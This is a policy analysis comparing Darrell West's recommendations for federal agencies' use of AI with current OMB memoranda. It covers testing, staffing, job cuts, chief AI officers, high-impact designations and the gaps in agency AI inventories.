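Emergencies make testing harder. West quotes a report that the Small Business Administration's new computer system for pandemic relief missed certain types of fraud and "sometimes awarded grants even when it spotted disqualifying features". A pilot might have caught these problems, but businesses needed the money quickly. West does not say how an agency should test software it needs immediately. The agency could prepare and test emergency systems in advance, or limit a new system to the simplest cases at first.

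### Why engineers are not enough

West wants lawyers, policy experts, social scientists and ethicists to work alongside engineers because AI can affect people in ways that a technical test will miss. At the webinar, Elizabeth Anne Watkins gave the example of software that helped decide how much to pay foster families. The payment depended partly on how anxious or disruptive the child was, so families received less money when their care helped the child improve. Some could no longer afford to care for children and had to stop. Caseworkers changed how they entered data to protect families' income. An engineer who confirmed that the software calculated every payment correctly could still miss this problem, which a social scientist would probably hear about quickly by interviewing the families.

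Hiring people from different fields does not guarantee that they can work together. Yang had studied AI development teams in many companies and found that data scientists would ask for a measure of fairness to optimize. Colleagues who studied users would reply that fairness depended on how people felt, and then the conversation often stalled. She wanted more people trained in both kinds of work.

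West wants many more federal employees to know enough to evaluate algorithms and recognize their risks, though he does not think every employee needs to write code. He proposes that agencies pay for courses and certificates throughout employees' careers and work with universities, community colleges and private training providers. Remote work would let agencies hire outside Washington. He also recommends short stints in government for private-sector experts, citing a group of cybersecurity professionals whom Michigan's governor can call on in an emergency.

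Young would also involve academics. The city of Austin has a single agreement with the University of Texas that covers several projects, and she thought similar agreements would let researchers evaluate federal pilots without negotiating new legal terms each time. She also wanted each agency to have a central team for responsible AI. Its staff could call another agency that had used the same vendor, which would be a simple way to reduce the repeated work West complained about.

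Pay is harder to fix. West acknowledged in 2021 that agencies struggle to outbid companies for technical talent. At the 2025 forum, Elaine Kamarck of Brookings said the government pays too little for its most skilled jobs, and that members of Congress would find it hard to defend higher salaries to voters who earn much less. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, said only about 4% of federal technologists were under 30 even before Trump's second term. Agencies can avoid some of the competition for recruits by training existing employees, although they can leave after training too.

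### Job cuts and the fear of failure

The federal government had begun hiring more of the people West wanted. By 2024, about 9% of its technical job listings, or 318 jobs, included AI skills, up from none in 2016. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the job cuts of 2025 then removed many of the people needed to introduce AI. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000. Many recent AI hires were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. The administration also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for agencies.

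The commentary gives no count of the AI specialists who left. Only about a quarter of the AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so probation may explain only part of the loss. Experienced technologists also left. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports that thousands of federal technologists left in total.

At the 2025 forum, West said that Musk had missed an opportunity to bring in badly needed technology, which the public might have supported. Instead, West thought, Musk had confused shrinking the government with shrinking its staff. When West relayed an audience member's question about how to bring technology specialists back, Moynihan hoped that many would find work in state and local government, and that senior staff would eventually have ways to return.

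Some of West's hiring advice has become harder to follow. He recommends using remote work to recruit people, but Moynihan said that some return-to-office policies seemed designed to encourage employees to leave. The government has started a program to hire technologists for fixed terms, but according to the Brookings commentary, it is unlikely to replace permanent staff. Employees who dislike a project can wait for the temporary experts to leave.

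The cuts may also have made employees less willing to experiment. West wanted leaders to create a culture in which people could take acceptable risks, partly by using sandboxes, which limit the harm from failed experiments. But DOGE presented AI as a way to reduce the workforce, and a sandbox does not reassure employees who expect to lose their jobs if an experiment succeeds. According to the commentary, employees worried about surveillance and their jobs may have quietly blocked pilots or resisted expanding useful systems. That is plausible, though the commentary includes no count of blocked pilots.

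The commentary recommends that agencies use AI to improve services rather than to cut staff, and that performance reviews reward responsible risk-taking. Stier suggested requiring inspectors general, who investigate problems inside agencies, to identify promising practices as well. That would give cautious managers successful examples to copy and help departments learn from one another.

### Who leads the work?

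Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that many agencies have a chief AI officer, a post that the Trump administration kept. Researchers found that 89% of the publicly announced officers also held another post, and almost all came from inside the government, FedScoop reported. Officials defended the arrangement as practical given tight deadlines and budgets, but the researchers warned that the workload could strain the officers. An internal appointee knows the agency, but one who already runs its computer systems may have little time to question a vendor's evidence or follow a pilot closely.

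Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 former chief AI officers and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. That makes sense if AI was usually an extra duty for people already established. It also suggests that creating the post alone does little to produce the new kind of mixed career West and Yang wanted.

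Short stints by private-sector experts bring in outside knowledge, but they raise a conflict of interest that West does not discuss. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, left government in 2026 to return to Palantir, a company that sells AI software to federal agencies. Such a move can be proper, but an expert who expects to return to a vendor should not help choose that vendor's products or write the tests they must pass. An agency using West's proposal would need to set these limits before the expert starts work.

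## How do federal rules and practice compare with West's advice?

When West published his two main reports, the chief White House instruction on agencies' own use of AI was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump had signed in December 2020. It set out nine principles and began the inventories by requiring agencies to list their AI uses. West's 2022 report for Brookings does not mention the order. OMB issued most of the detailed rules later, and they now overlap with much of the advice in his six steps.

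No title on West's list, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, refers to an OMB memorandum, so the comparison below is this report's, not his. Similarities between his advice and the rules do not show that he influenced them, because he took many of his ideas from other researchers and OMB could have done the same.

### Which rules are in force?

In 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. M-24-10 set special rules for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On April 3, 2025, the second Trump administration replaced both memoranda with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. Executive Order 13960 remains in effect,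 and both new memoranda refer agencies to its principles.

A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), describes such documents as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures an agency can follow. West had complained in 2022 that agencies lacked those procedures.

The change of administration altered the rules less than one might expect. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that sensitive uses still need testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a chance for people to intervene. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, see a bigger shift in purpose. They think that managing risk was central under Biden, and that under Trump it supports the main goal of adopting AI quickly. Part of their evidence is that 89% of the current members of the Chief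 AI Officers Council came from another government job, compared with 19% under Biden. This evidence is thin because they found only nine current members, but the text of M-25-21 supports their reading. OMB's instruction to agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" comes before the memo's safeguards.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), appears to be OMB's newest on AI. It covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Agencies that buy these models must put two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality," into the contract. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the principles to its own purchasing in May. The Pentagon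 issued similar guidance in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

None of the three memoranda fully covers national security systems, which have separate policies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump told these agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. An executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry followed in September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the launch, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

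The memoranda bind agencies, but OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. Someone harmed by an agency's failure to follow that memorandum would have to rely on another law.

### How does a use become "high-impact"?

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on someone's privacy, health, job or access to government services. An agency works through the question as follows:

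1. An official checks the use against 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include detecting fraud against government services, deciding on benefits, diagnosing patients, hiring federal employees and monitoring social media for law enforcement. A use outside the list still counts if it meets the definition.
2. If the use is on the list but the official thinks it does not meet the definition, the official explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. The agency must publish a summary.
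3. For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. It tests the system beforehand, completes an impact assessment, monitors the system in use, trains its operators and provides human oversight. It also offers affected people a human review and an appeal "when appropriate," and gives users and the public a way to comment.
4. If the agency does not follow a practice, it must obtain a waiver or safely stop using the AI.

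Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, after consulting other officials. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the officer must recertify it every year. Deciding what counts as an "unacceptable impediment" requires a lot of judgment, and the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

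Fraud detection, which West discussed first, is therefore presumed to be high-impact. But in his preferred design, software flags a case and a person decides. An agency could argue that the person's review, rather than the flag, is the principal basis for the decision.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, made this kind of argument in August 2026. Hiring decisions are on OMB's list, but OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) explains that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. OPM wanted to help agencies it considered "overly cautious." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that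 the safeguards might not cover AI that summarizes and recommends candidates, even when it greatly affects who gets hired.

His objection is persuasive, in part because OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. In the Allegheny County study, even staff who could check the original records often acted on scores that were too high. An agency that relies on OPM's argument should have to show that its reviewers often disagree with the system when it is wrong.

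Inconsistent wording adds to the confusion. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis," which allows several, while OMB restates the definition in M-25-22 as "the primary basis," which allows only one.

OMB's memo M-25-21 also defines AI. West said a code of conduct must do this, but he did not offer a definition himself. The memo's definition covers even simple machine learning but leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. An American system similar to SyRI, the Dutch fraud system, would therefore fall outside the memo if officials had written all its scoring rules.

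### West's advice and the current rules

| Topic | West recommends | Current rule | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct codes | A code for each agency, with shared principles and rules for its own mission | Agencies set expectations for staff and write a policy on generative AI (M-25-21) | Expectations do. OMB only encourages agencies to keep their own AI principles |
| Testing and benchmarks | Clear measures of performance and fairness, plus technical standards | Agencies test high-impact AI before use and monitor it afterward (M-25-21) | Yes, but OMB sets no error rate or fairness measure |
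| Human oversight | People involved in "some types" of decisions | Suitable oversight, trained operators, human review and appeals (M-25-21) | Yes, for high-impact uses, though appeals apply "when appropriate" |
| Audits and transparency | Access for outside auditors, open-source software and shared data | A reviewer inside the agency, a public inventory and shared code (M-25-21) | Yes, with exemptions. No outside audit |
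| Pilots | Public notice, comments and a bias check before the pilot | The chief AI officer certifies a small, short pilot (M-25-21) | Certification does. The seven practices apply only "where practicable" |
| Purchasing | A faster process that helps officials choose suitable products | Contracts allow regular testing and make it easier to change vendors (M-25-22). Neutrality terms for language models (M-26-04) | Mostly. Notice of new features is optional |
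| Staff | Engineers working with lawyers, social scientists and ethicists, and paid training | Training for operators of high-impact AI (M-25-21) and mixed teams for purchases (M-25-22) | Training does. OMB only encourages agencies to hire AI specialists |

OMB is more specific than West about who must act and when. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the seven practices in place. A named official must accept the risk of each high-impact use in writing, and the agency must stop any use that does not comply. West sets no deadlines and does not say who should shut down a failing system. He also says little about appeals, which are important to someone who has wrongly lost a benefit.

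West asks for more outside scrutiny than OMB requires. OMB's independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system but works for the same agency, and may be reluctant to criticize a project its leaders want. OMB's examples of people to involve in a purchase include experts in privacy, civil rights and law, but not ethicists. West also wants a ban on using AI to monitor people's public statements, while OMB allows law enforcement to monitor social media with AI if it follows the minimum practices.

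The biggest difference concerns pilots. West wants the public to see and challenge a system before the pilot begins, while OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices. The exemption makes experiments easier, and OMB says people should be able to opt out "when possible." But OMB sets no maximum size or length for pilots, so an agency could avoid the full requirements by keeping a system in a pilot for a long time.

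OMB's purchasing rules fill several gaps in West's advice. M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, and an agency doing its own evaluation must use data it has chosen. The vendor should not have access to that data, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to later extensions of older contracts.

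M-26-04 is less relevant to West's concerns than its title suggests. West worries about bias against groups of people, such as loan applicants of one race, while the memorandum's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A chatbot could be politically neutral and still give worse answers to people who write poor English. Vendors also have to supply test results only if an agency asks for them.

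### What do agencies report using?

Valerie Wirtschafter's April 2026 study for Brookings is the fullest account of how agencies are adopting AI. She examined the inventories from 2023 to 2025, OMB's memoranda, federal job listings and organizations' comments to the White House. She also interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies. She thanked West, among others, for feedback and support, so her study is not entirely separate from his work.

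| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 710 | about 2,130 | over 3,600 |
| Share from the five agencies with the most uses | 65.5% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Uses in the sensitive categories | no figure | 351 | 445 |
| Sensitive uses as a share of the total | no figure | 16.5% | 12.3% |

The number of agencies reporting AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. Large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) reported an average of 211 uses in 2025, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. The health department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice reported the most. The Veterans Affairs list has 367 entries, from tools clinicians use during patient care to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*).

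Some of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting instructions. The count is also a poor measure of how much agencies use AI, because one entry may be a chatbot for a whole department and another a small experiment. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still in the pilot stage or earlier.

Wirtschafter found several bottlenecks, some of which West had described in 2021. Fewer than 3% of more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Managers avoided risk, and the technologists who had expanded successful pilots said a supportive supervisor made a big difference. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, and AI changes a lot in that time. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role.

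In M-25-21, OMB asks agencies to collect feedback from the public as a safeguard. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies need OMB's approval for some public surveys, and getting it takes six to nine months.

Some organizations have made progress with experiments and training. A Library of Congress official said at the October 2026 event that Will covered that the library often receives more proposals for its AI sandbox than it can support. The library is part of Congress, so OMB's rules do not apply to it. The State Department now teaches new foreign service officers which AI tools they can use and how they should not use them.

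Wirtschafter recommends better career paths for technologists, AI training that counts in performance reviews, simpler approval rules and steadier funding for new technology. To build trust, she wants one public website with every agency's AI documents, and consistent identification numbers for AI uses. She advises agencies to favor uses that clearly improve services, and to avoid punitive ones without good evidence of a public benefit and strong protections. This is a more cautious starting point than West's, which includes fraud detection, a use that can lead to punishment.

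### What do the inventories leave out?

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the largest federal buyer of AI, from the public lists of AI uses. It also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Other agencies can withhold uses that the law protects from disclosure, but they cannot withhold uses to avoid embarrassment. Wirtschafter adds that the lists do not account for DOGE's uses of AI.

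Agencies also apply the rules differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that AI uses were not high-impact when their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labeled its uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. One Justice Department office called PATTERN high-impact and another did not, for what appears to be the same tool. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has played a part in decisions about early release.

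Uses are hard to follow from one year to the next because many entries have no consistent identification number, partly because OMB lets agencies delete the numbers from their public lists. Wirtschafter matched names to compare more than 1,000 uses across 2024 and 2025. Of those in the Biden-era sensitive categories, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Eight others became high-impact for the first time. This suggests that the new definition left most protections in place, at least for uses that kept the same name.

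The inventories are weakest on safeguards. Wirtschafter's Brookings study found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required details. She counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as still in progress.

This does not show how many agencies missed the April 3, 2026 deadline. Public inventories were due on January 28, and her study appeared 12 days after the deadline. OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to show compliance, so later versions may show more of it. Still, agencies had faced similar requirements since 2024, and these systems were already affecting people.

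According to Wirtschafter, GAO concluded that OMB's guidance does not fully address the privacy risks of agencies' AI, including risks to sensitive data. GAO recommended that OMB identify the known risks that agencies' policies should cover and help agencies share ways of dealing with them. West made privacy a basic principle in 2022 but gave agencies little detail on how to protect it.

### What happens when AI helps write regulations?

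West's 2022 report does not discuss AI in rulemaking, the process by which agencies write regulations. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final decision, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern by July 2026 that AI could make such decisions harder to explain and defend. The Trump administration was trying to repeal many regulations at the time.

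The inventories may not show much about this. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts and summarizing long reports. A chatbot that drafts a regulation could therefore appear under the same general entry as one that drafts a newsletter, unless the agency considers the use high-impact. Rulemaking is not among the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact, although a regulation can affect far more people than a single benefit decision.

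Records could be incomplete too. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance that exempts federal employees from the usual retention rules when they use AI for "personal convenience." Writing a regulation probably wouldn't count, but an employee might think a quick AI summary of public comments does, even if the summary influenced which objections the agency answered. An agency could avoid the problem by stating in each proposed rule what it used AI for and keeping the AI's output with the rest of the record.

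### What can't an inventory show?

Even a complete inventory would not show whether a system works. For a high-impact use, the form covers whether the agency tested the system, completed an impact assessment and set up an appeals process, but not the error rate, how many people appealed or how many of them won. The agency describes the benefits it expects, but not those it has achieved.

Fairness is just as hard to judge. On the form, agencies list the demographic facts a model explicitly uses, so an agency could truthfully list none for a model that relies on a proxy for race. An agency could also report every safeguard as complete for a fraud system that flags honest people in one group twice as often as in another. To reveal that disparity, it would have to publish the test results for each group.
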